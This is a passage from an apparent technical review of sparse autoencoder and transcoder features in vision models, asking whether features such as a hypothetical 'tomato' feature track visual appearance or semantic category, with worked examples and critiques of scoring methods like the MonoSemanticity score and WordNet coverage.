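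The features came from a sparse autoencoder that learned about 12,000 of them from DINOv3's vectors for whole images. An earlier draft of *Playing with Vision Embeddings* specifies that these vectors were 384-entry CLS tokens. To generate an image, Jensen started with a target direction and repeatedly adjusted the pixels until DINOv3's vector for the image pointed the same way. Jensen did not use a photograph of a corn arch or get either direction by editing a photograph.

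The result suggests that the corn feature can add a bumpy yellow texture to an object whose shape comes from elsewhere. If the tomato feature worked the same way, adding it to an arch might produce an arch with red, glossy skin. But according to the draft, combining the corn feature with a feature for screws produced screws lying on corn, so the corn appeared as an object rather than a texture. The draft raises the possibility that some features encode texture and others structure, but concludes that these tools make it hard to tell.

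Jensen's image-generation method may itself favour mixtures. If two decoder directions are perpendicular and equally long, an image that matches only one of them has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to their sum. A higher similarity requires an image that partly matches both. The method also optimizes many different crops of the image to match the target, so corn and an arch on opposite sides of the picture would score poorly, because many crops would show only one. If the arch were made of corn, more crops would show both, whether the feature tracks the texture of kernels or corn as a category.

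Jensen also warns that the generated images have higher saturation and contrast than real photographs and contain misplaced or duplicated objects. A vivid colour in such an image is therefore weak evidence that the feature encodes colour.

Generated images can still suggest hypotheses to test with real ones. The draft describes two features that seemed to represent strawberries. The image for feature 1511 showed a single whole strawberry, and the image for feature 2314 showed many. Jensen measured their activations on pictures of strawberries in different sizes and numbers. Feature 1511 was more active for large strawberries and feature 2314 for smaller ones, and adding more strawberries shifted activation from feature 1511 to feature 2314. Replacing a large whole strawberry with a large sliced one reduced feature 1511's activation from 0.511 to 0.067, but feature 2314's only from 0.218 to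 0.160.

A sliced strawberry is still a strawberry, so feature 1511 doesn't track the whole category. It could be a conjunction feature for strawberries that are large, single and whole, or an appearance feature for a seeded red surface with a green top. Testing it on a picture of a strawberry-shaped cushion with printed seeds would help decide between the two. Jensen's tests used very few pictures, but they are unusually close to the tests that should be run on the tomato feature.

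### Removing red from a generated apple

At least one image generator has features specific to redness. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1, which generates images from text prompts. They used transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input vector, while a transcoder predicts the output of one of the model's small networks from that network's input. Each transcoder feature therefore detects something in the input and adds something to the output.

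One feature in the image-processing part of the model was active on red regions of any object, which makes it a good example of an appearance feature. Mazur and colleagues traced its activation to three kinds of feature in the prompt-processing part: those for the word "red", for related colours such as orange and purple, and for things that are usually red, such as tomatoes. A feature that responds to the word "tomatoes" can therefore help make part of a picture red.

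They then tried to change the colour of an apple, using the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table". Suppressing the red features mostly produced green apples. Amplifying blue features alone had no visible effect, but doing both produced a blue apple in three of five attempts. The object remained an apple when it was no longer red, so this generator can represent object and colour separately. Five attempts with one prompt are a small test, though, and green was probably the model's next most likely apple colour, since nothing in the edit promoted green.

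A larger experiment used eight prompts for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign or a blue pomegranate, with 30 images for each. FLUX.1 often made the object red instead of the requested colour. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature alone or together with three features from the prompt side. The table gives the percentage of images with each result, as judged by a person who didn't know which edit had produced them.

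| Suppressed features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Red feature and three that are often active with it | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Red feature and three traced as its sources | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

Suppressing the red feature alone never destroyed the object but often left it red. Suppressing the prompt-side sources as well changed the colour more reliably but sometimes removed the object. When this combined edit was used to make a strawberry blue, it destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images. Mazur and colleagues suggest that this happens when colour is part of what makes an object recognisable. The prompt-side features may also have carried more than colour, since a feature for red things could contribute to their shape. The experiment did not include tomatoes, which might behave like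 either apples or strawberries.

In a related experiment, Mazur and colleagues used prompts about baseball bats and suppressed features for related words such as "batter" and "glove". In 87.5% of images, the object kept its shape but lost what identified it as a baseball bat, sometimes becoming a plain wooden stick. Suppressing features for the bat itself had this effect in only 27.1% of images and more often replaced or removed the object. Features for an object's context can therefore affect whether it looks like a member of its category, even when they are not active on its name.

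FLUX.1 is a generator, so these findings don't establish that CLIP or DINO separates colour from category in the same way. A generator has to give every object a colour, whereas a recognition model can sometimes work without using colour. The edits were also extreme. In the experiment with unusual colours, the researchers multiplied activations by −80, which pushes the model far outside its normal range and may cause some of the damage by itself.

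### What a feature detects and what it writes

Training adjusts a feature's encoder row and decoder direction separately, so what activates the feature need not match what it adds. Suppose the tomato feature's encoder adds 3 for a tomato and 2 for redness, and its threshold subtracts 1. The activation is then 4 for a ripe tomato, 2 for a green one and 1 for a red ball. The decoder direction might still carry only the category. Look-alike tests would then show that the feature is sensitive to red, while amplifying it would make things more tomato-like but no redder. Both results would be correct, because the first reflects the encoder and the second reflects the decoder.

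Such a mismatch can persist when redness helps predict tomatoes in the training images. The feature would wrongly add some "tomato" to the reconstruction of a red ball, but if red balls are rare, the error raises the training loss only slightly.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured a similar difference in the language model Gemma 2. For each feature, they listed the words that its decoder direction promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating words that are on this list, and its output score is how much amplifying the feature makes the model favour a word on the list. Few features scored highly on both. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores.

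One late feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The words that activated it weren't on its list, but amplifying it made the model write about hair. An early feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it either had no useful effect or made the model repeat "school". Choosing features by output score made steering two to three times more effective. The features that best detect something may therefore be poor choices for making the model produce it.

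Names based on a feature's top examples can be wrong for the same reason. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied features in two language models that were most active where the model described itself as an AI. Steering these features changed the text to a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in the other. A vision feature named "tomato" from its top images could similarly add redness, moisture or the look of a salad when steered.

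The effect can also vary from one input to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring feature-effect consistency, which is how similar the effects of changing a feature are across contexts. For the tomato feature, a researcher would change it in images of tomatoes in salads, on pizzas, on plain backgrounds and in drawings. If suppressing it lowers the score for "tomato" on a plain background but the score for "pizza" in a restaurant, a test on only one photograph would be misleading.

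In vision models, the observed effect also depends on the network that receives the edited vectors. DINO produces only vectors, so a researcher has to attach a classifier or an image decoder to see any result. A bird classifier may use a colour feature to separate two species, while an image decoder may use it to set the colour of the feathers. A feature with no effect on the classifier's output could still change the decoded image.

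Turning one feature up or down also assumes that what it represents varies along a single line. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun group directions into blocks instead. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, moving through one block produced pretzels with different twists and braids. Moving through another changed the milk pattern, the cup and the spoon's position in pictures of coffee. In DINOv3, most blocks effectively used two to four dimensions.

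A model could represent tomatoes in the same way, with the block standing for the category and the position within it for ripeness, size or slicing. A sparse autoencoder might divide that region among several features. Amplifying one could make a tomato redder, and amplifying another could make it look sliced. Each would look like an appearance feature when edited alone, even though neither would change a red ball.

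## Scoring many features against similarity, annotations and human judgement

Edits, look-alikes and attribution maps test one feature at a time, but a dictionary can hold tens of thousands. To compare whole dictionaries, researchers automatically score every feature. Most of these scores measure whether a feature responds to one thing, but a high score often doesn't show whether that thing is a visual appearance or a semantic category.

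### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced the MonoSemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another.

1. Run a large collection of images through the model and record the feature's activation on each one.
2. Rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
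3. Pass the same images through a second vision model, the comparing encoder, which turns each image into a vector. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
4. Average the similarity over all pairs of images, giving each pair a weight equal to the product of its two rescaled activations.

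For feature $k$, with rescaled activation $\tilde a_n$ on image $n$ and similarity $s_{nm}$ between images $n$ and $m$, this is

$$\text{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

Pach and colleagues print a different divisor, $N(N-1)$, the number of ordered pairs among $N$ images. But they describe the score as a weighted average and report values of 1.00. A feature that is inactive on most images could reach 1.00 only with the divisor above.

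Suppose only three images in a collection activate either of two features: a ripe tomato, a green tomato and a red ball. The category feature's rescaled activations on them are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, and the appearance feature's are 1.0, 0.1 and 0.8. For the category feature, the two tomatoes have a weight of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, the ripe tomato and the ball 0.1, and the green tomato and the ball 0.08. If the comparing encoder groups images by kind of object, the score is

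$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.08 \times 0.1}{0.8 + 0.1 + 0.08} = \frac{0.668}{0.98} \approx 0.68$$

The table gives the scores for this encoder and two others. All the numbers are invented.

| | Encoder that groups by kind | Encoder that groups by look | Encoder sensitive to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of ripe and green tomato | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Similarity of ripe tomato and red ball | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
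| Similarity of green tomato and red ball | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Score of the category feature** | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| **Score of the appearance feature** | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The score depends on which images the comparing encoder represents as similar. If the encoder is sensitive to both category and appearance, a feature for tomatoes and a feature for red, round things get the same high score. The choice of encoder would matter less with ordinary photographs, but only because nearly all the images would show ripe tomatoes, which are alike in both category and appearance.

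### Results with two comparing encoders

Pach and colleagues applied the score to a large CLIP model and mainly used DINOv2 to compare the images. The best of CLIP's own units scored 0.01. In autoencoders with only as many features as CLIP had units, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. In the autoencoders with the most features, the best feature scored 1.00.

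The best feature's score is weak evidence about the rest of a dictionary, because a feature active on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. Average scores are much lower. For the output of CLIP's final layer, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 across the dictionaries, compared with 0.01 for CLIP's own units.

The scores changed when a smaller CLIP model replaced DINOv2 for comparing the images. CLIP's own units averaged 0.48, and the autoencoder features averaged between 0.54 and 0.62. A unit that responds about equally to everything scores roughly the average similarity of two random images, which is evidently close to 0 for DINOv2 and close to 0.5 for CLIP. A score of 0.5 therefore indicates that a feature's images have a lot in common when DINOv2 is used, but almost nothing when CLIP is used. The average feature scored higher than the average unit with both encoders.

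The score also favours narrow features. In one experiment on photographs of plants and animals, Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder whose features come in five nested groups, which tend to run from general to specific. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. A feature that responds to ripe, green, sliced and drawn tomatoes would probably score lower than one that responds only to close-ups of ripe ones, although the first is the better category feature. Features that consistently track appearance can also score low. Pach and colleagues describe a feature for polka dots. If such a feature responds to dots on dresses, mugs and umbrellas, it tracks a single look, but it would score low when similarity is measured with an encoder that groups images by object.

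### People choosing between sets of images

To test whether the score matches human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two features and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The study had 1,000 pairs of features and 71 participants. Three people judged each pair, and the majority answer was used.

People chose the feature with the higher score 79% of the time overall. Agreement was 56%, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1. It rose steadily as the difference grew and exceeded 90% for the largest differences.

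The score therefore measures something people can see, but the question they were asked combines looking similar with being focused on one kind of object. Someone could reasonably choose either a set of red balls, cherries and tomatoes, which look alike, or a set of ripe, green and sketched tomatoes, which are all one kind of object. Scores from DINOv2 and CLIP agreed with people about equally often. Pairs of features that the two encoders rank in opposite orders would better show which kind of similarity people had in mind.

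### Matching features to annotated concepts

Klotz and colleagues used human annotations of ordinary photographs to choose which features to test on their edited images. They compared each photograph's annotations with the features active on it, counting a feature as active if its activation was above zero.

The measure of fit is the F1 score. For a concept and a feature, let TP be the number of photographs where the concept is present and the feature is active, FP the number where only the feature is active, and FN the number where only the concept is present. Then

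$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

Suppose 100 photographs in a collection contain tomatoes, and a feature is active in 72 of them and in 18 others. Its F1 score is 144 / (144 + 18 + 28), or about 0.76. (These figures and those in the next two paragraphs are invented.)

Klotz and colleagues also allow several features to match one concept. Their procedure picks the feature that fits best, sets aside the photographs that feature accounts for, and then picks the feature that best fits the rest. It stops when another feature would not improve the combined fit, or when it reaches a limit, normally three features. If a second feature is active in 20 of the 28 remaining tomato photographs and in 5 new ones without tomatoes, the combined score rises to 184 / (184 + 23 + 8), or about 0.86. The first feature might respond only to ripe tomatoes and the second only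 to green ones. Both would then be conjunction features that track the category only as a pair.

A feature can fit a category label well and still track appearance. Suppose a collection has 100 photographs with tomatoes and 100 with something red, glossy and round, with 95 photographs in both groups. A feature that perfectly detects red, glossy, round things has an F1 score of 1 for that appearance, but it also scores 190 / (190 + 5 + 5) = 0.95 for "tomato". If the annotators recorded only the objects, a researcher would see only the 0.95 and name the feature "tomato".

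Large dictionaries can fit annotations well by chance, because they offer more features to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. When up to ten features could match a concept, one type of autoencoder had an adjusted score on everyday scenes of 0.34 with 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048. Linear classifiers trained on the models' original vectors did much better than any of the autoencoders, so the matched features lacked much of the information about the annotated concepts that the vectors contained.

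### Colours, bird parts and everyday objects

The fit was notably better for 80 kinds of everyday object than for 312 attributes of birds, such as crown colour or breast pattern. Klotz and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller number of object labels and the clearer distinctions between them. The two sets of results also come from different photographs and separately trained autoencoders, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that features track categories better than appearance. A fairer comparison would use annotations of both objects and appearance in the same photographs. Klotz and colleagues don't give separate averages for colours, patterns and shapes.

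The individual examples are more informative. All four top images for "orange upperparts" showed orange birds, but in three of them the orange was on the underparts. The matched features seem to track the colour wherever it appears. That would make them good appearance features, but they score poorly because the annotations count those three images as errors. The top images for a cone-shaped bill and for brown upperparts all had the right label, but none did for purple underparts, which are rare in the collection.

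The object labels had mixed results too. The top images for "giraffe" all showed giraffes at every dictionary size, but no other animal in the collection has a giraffe's coat, so the features could be tracking the coat. With the larger dictionary, the top images for "horse" included one of a dog and one of a bench. The dog could mean that the feature responds to four-legged animals, but that wouldn't explain the bench.

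Among the bird dictionaries, those that fit the annotations better also tended to respond better when an editor changed the attribute. Among the dictionaries for everyday scenes, the correlation between fit and response was close to zero when groups of features could match a label, and negative when only one feature could. One possible reason is that objects in a busy scene usually appear with other objects, so a feature for the surroundings can fit an object's label and stay active after the object is removed.

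### Features that cover a WordNet group

A feature that responds to several related categories may represent a broader category. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Olson, Hinck and colleagues looked for such features in DINOv2. They trained an autoencoder on the CLS token at each of the model's 40 layers and compared the ImageNet categories that activated each feature with groups in WordNet.

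Let $C$ be the set of categories for which a feature is active, let $h$ be the smallest WordNet group that contains all of them, and let $L(h)$ be all the ImageNet categories in that group. The ontological coverage is

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

A feature's coverage is the number of categories it is active for divided by the number in the smallest group that contains them all. Coverage is 1 if the feature is active for every category in a group and for none outside it. One feature was active for seven of ImageNet's 59 kinds of bird, so its coverage was 7/59, or about 0.119. A single stray response can lower coverage sharply. If a feature for all five of ImageNet's sharks and rays was also active for tennis balls, the smallest group containing all six would include nearly all of the 1,000 categories, and coverage would drop from 1 to about 0.006.

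At layer 36, near the end of the model, 90 features that were active for more than one category had a coverage of 1. Their groups included whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays. In the broader study that also tested classifiers on sketches and artworks, Olson and colleagues compared autoencoder features from all layers with random directions and DINOv2's original units. Coverage was above 0.99 for 479 of the 491,520 autoencoder features, 6 of the 491,520 random directions, and none of the 61,440 original units. Chance can't explain most of these 479 features, but they make up only about 0.1% of the autoencoder features.

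High coverage is strong evidence against a simple colour feature, since red things, for example, are scattered across WordNet. It is weaker evidence against features for other aspects of appearance, because members of a WordNet group often look alike. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* does not control for this. ImageNet has only two kinds of whale, the grey whale and the killer whale, so a feature for large, dark, smooth bodies in open water could respond to both and to nothing else in the dataset. A similar problem arises with warships, since most are grey and photographed at sea.

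The woodwind feature is better evidence of a semantic category. WordNet classifies the saxophone as a woodwind, although it is made of brass and looks more like a French horn than a flute. A feature with full coverage of woodwinds has to respond to flutes and saxophones but not to French horns or trombones, which is hard to explain by overall shape or colour. It could still depend on a shared part, such as rows of keys. A feature for sharks and rays has to respond to both hammerheads and flat stingrays but not to killer whales. These groups already provide some of the look-alikes that a researcher would otherwise have to collect.

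The tomato feature couldn't benefit from this test because ImageNet has no tomato category. A feature that responded only to tomatoes might be active on images of pizza, burritos and cheeseburgers, and its coverage would depend on how WordNet groups those dishes.

### Predicting activations from a description

The captioning procedure described earlier gives each feature an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model's description of the feature predicts its activations. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the procedure from research on language models. They scale each feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and compare predicted and actual values for 160 image patches, 16 from each of ten images. A dictionary's score is the average for its 200 most active usable features.

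The language model described one feature of an autoencoder trained on DINOv2's patch vectors as responding to greenery, particularly the shapes, veins and textures of leaves, grass and other plants. The score was high, at 0.76, but the description combines a colour, a texture, several shapes and a category, and the score doesn't show which of them improved the predictions. One of the patches used to name the feature showed blue sky and white clouds, and the feature's activation on it was 6, the same as on a patch showing a green leaf.

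Chiaburu and colleagues also ran a small user study. Participants saw five top images for each of two features, with the activation marked on each patch as low, medium or high, and described what the feature responded to. They then predicted the activations for ten more images per feature. Of the 21 participants, 16 gave descriptions specific enough to use.

The language model and the participants tended to do well or badly on the same images. Their scores correlated at 0.62 across 14 images, after the researchers excluded 6 on which the feature was inactive. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model predicted activations better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for the first feature and 0.88 against 0.63 for the second. In a separate check with another autoencoder, shuffling the captions between patches reduced the score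 to about zero, so the captions carry useful information.

People found both features in the user study, "branches" and "water", fairly easy to name, but participants disagreed about what kind of thing the water feature tracked. One wrote that it detected a water surface, another that it responded to texture and wave patterns, and a third that it seemed to focus on the colour of the water. The first describes a semantic category and the other two describe visual appearance, but under all three descriptions, activations would be high for patches of lake and low for patches of feather. In photographs of birds, both features may also be context features for some species.

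### Do the scores agree?

If all these scores measured a dictionary's interpretability, dictionaries that score high on one would tend to score high on the others. Chiaburu and colleagues computed several common measures for 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. The table gives each measure's correlation with the automated interpretability score, calculated from the averages they report.

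| Measure | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | −0.33 |
| Reconstruction quality | How well the autoencoder rebuilds the model's vectors | 0.22 |
| Density | Share of features active on a typical patch | −0.18 |
| Coherence | Greatest similarity between two decoder directions | −0.16 |
| Out-of-distribution score | Distance from decoder directions to the nearest real patch vectors | 0.04 |

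None of these correlations was strong, and most pairs of measures in the table were also only weakly or moderately correlated with each other. The three exceptions were density with coherence (−0.91), density with the out-of-distribution score (0.79), and coherence with the out-of-distribution score (−0.86). Two of the three had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected. In theory, an autoencoder with few active features should have clearly distinct decoder directions, but the sparser autoencoders had pairs of nearly identical directions.

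Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to establish that features are interpretable. The results support this, but they are weaker evidence that the measures are unrelated. With 27 combinations, a correlation of −0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.63 to 0.05. The combinations also aren't independent, because they come from only three types of autoencoder. Density hardly varies within a type, so its correlations mostly reflect differences between the types. All the correlations compare averages for whole dictionaries. Within one dictionary, the features with the most similar images might still be the easiest to describe, and a researcher deciding which feature names to trust would want to know whether they are.

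The MonoSemanticity score result has a further problem, because Chiaburu and colleagues used the printed divisor, the number of all pairs of images. A feature therefore loses points for every image on which it is inactive. In the three-image example, adding 97 images that don't activate the category feature would leave its score at 0.68 with the weighted average but reduce it to about 0.0001 with the printed divisor. This could explain why their reported averages are very low, from 0.0004 to 0.106, and why the densest autoencoder scored highest and the sparsest lowest for all nine pairings of vision model and dataset.

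They also used a different encoder to measure image similarity for each vision model, which makes scores hard to compare between models. The highest scores all came from the model for which they used SigLIP. That may be because SigLIP gives high similarity scores to any two images, as with CLIP in the earlier study.

The divisor may also explain why two studies disagree. Pach and colleagues found that autoencoder features scored far above the original units. Chiaburu and colleagues found the reverse for DINOv2's final layer on bird photographs, where the features scored 0.050 and the original units, which are active on many more images, scored 0.060. The features did better on the automated interpretability score, 0.35 to 0.28.

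Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. The average MonoSemanticity score changed little between the three, on both birds and everyday scenes, while their own measures of fit and of response to edits were clearly lower for the untrained autoencoder and the random activations. This suggests the average score is a poor way to judge a dictionary. The score is less of a problem for picking out individual features, which is what Pach and colleagues designed it for. A collection of only bird images also leaves the score little room to vary, because any two of the images are fairly similar.

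### Rating dimensions as visual or semantic

None of the scores above is a direct judgement of whether a feature tracks appearance or category. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) asked people for that judgement in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, though not about autoencoder features. They compared humans with VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014.

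Their data came from a task of picking the odd one out of three images. They used 4.7 million existing human choices, covering images of 1,854 kinds of object. For VGG-16, they used the vectors from its second-to-last layer to find the two most similar images in each set of three, and counted the third as the network's choice. They did this for 20 million sets.

They then gave each object a short list of non-negative numbers, most of them close to zero, and adjusted the numbers until they predicted the choices. The lists had 70 positions, or dimensions, for VGG-16 and 68 for humans. Like autoencoder features, these dimensions are sparse, and people can name them from their top images. But a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's activations, while these dimensions only have to predict which images go together, so they would leave out anything in the network that doesn't affect those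 choices.

Two experts looked at the top images for each dimension and rated the dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic, a mixture or unclear. They didn't know whether a dimension came from a person or a network. They agreed on about 82% of the ratings, and a third rater settled the rest.

The raters found 8.6% of VGG-16's dimensions and 7.4% of the human dimensions unclear. Mahner and colleagues' chart of the other shares shows that semantic dimensions clearly dominated in humans, with only a few mixed ones, while visual and mixed dimensions made up a much larger share for VGG-16. A separate text-based analysis found a similar pattern, so the raters' biases probably don't fully explain it.

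The difference was larger in the choices. For each set of three images, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most to the choice. This was usually a semantic dimension for humans, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for VGG-16, even when it made the same choice as people. For example, a person could group a tomato with a cherry because both are fruit, while the network could group them because both are red and round.

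The raters judged a dimension by its top images, so their ratings can mislead in the same way as names chosen from those images. For example, the human and VGG-16 versions of one animal dimension shared many of their strongest images. But the human version was consistently high for animals, while VGG-16's was very low for some animals and high for other natural objects, cages and wire mesh. Cages and mesh often appear in photographs of animals, so VGG-16's dimension may partly track context.

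Mahner and colleagues had already checked VGG-16's dimensions with heatmaps, generated images, and edits to colour, shape and background. These checks largely supported the names. The mismatch became clear only when they looked for images that scored high on one version of a dimension and low on the other. A similar search could help with autoencoder features. A researcher could ask people to rate how tomato-like each image in a collection is, then look at the images where the ratings and the tomato feature's activation differ most.

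VGG-16 is an old network, and results from it may not apply to the models in most autoencoder studies. Mahner and colleagues also rated dimensions from four other networks, including CLIP. All four had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than humans did. The visual bias was smaller in CLIP than in VGG-16. CLIP's training on captions could be one reason, but it was also trained on a much larger and more varied set of images, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

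## How the answer differs between models, layers and dictionaries

A tomato feature comes from one layer of one vision model and one training run of one autoencoder. A different vision model might not group ripe and green tomatoes at all, while a different autoencoder trained on the same model might divide the group in another way. These differences can look alike in a list of features, but only the first reflects a difference between vision models.

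### CLIP and DINOv2

Stevens and colleagues trained one autoencoder on CLIP and another on DINOv2, each with 24,576 features. They trained both on patch vectors from the eleventh of the model's twelve layers, using ImageNet photographs as input. They inspected features by hand and described four CLIP features that seem to represent abstract categories.

| CLIP feature | Responds to | Closest DINOv2 feature |
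|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro, the flag, the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag | Active on the Brazilian images, but its top ImageNet images show lamps |
| Germany | The Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols, but not the Belgian flag | Not given |
| United States | National symbols and a portrait of George Washington, but not one of Louis XIV | Not given |
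| Accidents | Crashed cars and planes, cartoon crashes, damaged metal | Not reliably active on the same images |

The Belgian flag is a good look-alike for the German one because it has the same three colours, in vertical instead of horizontal stripes. A feature for those colours would respond to both flags but not to the Brandenburg Gate. It is less clear what the accident feature tracks. It responds to damaged metal, which suggests texture, but texture wouldn't explain why it also responds to cartoons.

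Stevens and colleagues conclude that CLIP's training on captions produces abstractions that DINOv2 lacks. The four features found in CLIP show that it has some, but two failed searches in DINOv2 are weak evidence that it has none. The search added up each feature's activations on chosen patches and kept the strongest features, so it could have missed a Brazil feature that was weaker than features for streets and sky. DINOv2's vectors might also distinguish Brazil even if the autoencoder has no separate feature for it. DINOv2 did have features for toilets, beds and paintings. Suppressing the toilet feature removed the toilet from a scene's predicted labels and barely changed the rest, so DINOv2's features aren't limited to simple colours and textures.

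CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images, so captions may not be the only cause. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this confound by training CLIP and DINO models with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. Linear classifiers on the two models' vectors had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, at 65.8% and 66.4%. The researchers then looked for image pairs with a similarity score above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that scored high only in CLIP tended to share a kind of object or some printed text, while those that scored high only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style.

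This is better evidence that training on captions favours categories, and it fits the smaller visual bias that Mahner and colleagues found in CLIP. DINO's usual training, which randomly changes colours, would suggest the opposite. Two numerical checks are less convincing. Images of different letters and digits had an average similarity of 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, but letters differ in shape as well as meaning. For patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO. This difference is very small, and the two models' similarities may not share a scale.

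Liu and colleagues compared whole-image vectors, not autoencoder features. Their results suggest that a feature that responds to tomatoes is more likely to track a red, glossy appearance in DINO than in CLIP, but either model could have both appearance and category features.

### Responding to the picture and the word

CLIP places images and text in one shared space, so a researcher can train a single autoencoder on both. If a feature responds to photographs of tomatoes and also to the sentence "there is a tomato on the table", that is stronger evidence that it tracks a category than a response to varied photographs alone. Photographs of ripe, green and sliced tomatoes may still share a visible part, such as the seeds or the stalk, but the sentence has no visual details in common with them.

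The text could still activate a feature for redness if the model associates the word "tomato" with red. The two-by-two test also works with text, by comparing "a green tomato" with "a red ball". A feature that responds to "a red ball" but not to "a green tomato" represents redness in both images and text.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked for features of this kind in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, all of which relate images to text. They trained autoencoders on the models' vectors for captioned photographs of everyday scenes. For each feature $i$, they calculated a modality score:

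$$\text{Modality}_i = \frac{\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{image}}}{\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{image}} + \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{text}}}$$

Here $\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{image}}$ and $\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{text}}$ are the feature's average activations on images and on text. A score of 1 means the feature responds only to images, and 0 means it responds only to text. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. Features that respond to only one modality also accounted for nearly all of the total activation. Features that respond to both images and text, which would be the best evidence for a category, are therefore uncommon.

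Papadimitriou and colleagues measured how well a vector's position along each decoder direction separated images from text. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, even though most features responded to only one modality.

The autoencoder's cutoff can explain why a feature responds to photographs of something but not to text about it. Suppose photographs of tomatoes score 2.2 on a feature, sentences about tomatoes score 1.9, and everything else scores about 0.3 (invented numbers). With a cutoff of 2.0, the feature responds only to photographs, though its direction still distinguishes tomatoes from other things in both images and text. When a feature doesn't respond to the word "tomato", its score may be just below the cutoff, so a researcher should check the raw score.

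Papadimitriou and colleagues also measured links between pairs of features with a bridge score. For feature $i$ on an image and feature $j$ on its caption, it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\right] \times (\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)$$

The first factor is the average product of the two features' activations over matching images and captions, and the second is the similarity of their decoder directions. Two features score highly only if they are often active together and point in similar directions. For example, one image feature for surfboards had links to a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

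An image feature for red, glossy surfaces could have a bridge to the word "tomato", so such a bridge is weaker evidence that a feature tracks semantic category than a single feature that responds to both the picture and the word. Comparing the image feature's bridge scores with text features for "tomato", "red" and "ball" would help show whether it tracks category or appearance.

The autoencoder's training can also change how well a feature's responses to images and text agree. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained autoencoders on both image patches and text inside Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images. They added a penalty that encourages each feature to cover one whole region of an image rather than several. AI models then wrote one description of each feature from its images and another from its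 text, and judged whether the two matched. With the penalty, the share of features with matching descriptions rose by 4.3% at layer 5, although Qwen2.5-VL itself was unchanged.

### Early layers, late layers and training time

One model can have a feature for red in an early layer and one for tomatoes in a late layer. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons throughout four twelve-layer vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2. They used CLIP to choose which of 20,000 common English words best matched the images that activated each neuron most, and kept only the labels that scored above the average for their layer.

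Colours were the largest group of labels in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. In one model, 19 first-layer neurons had the label "green". Textures and materials were most common in early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues describe a similar progression from low-level patterns to high-level semantics in about 6,600 autoencoder features.

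A late-layer neuron labelled "tomato" could still track visual appearance, because the label comes from the images that activate it most. The colour labels are probably more reliable, since the method could have chosen an object's name if the images had all shown one kind of object. Autoencoder studies often use late layers, so category features may make up a larger share of the features they find than of those in the whole model.

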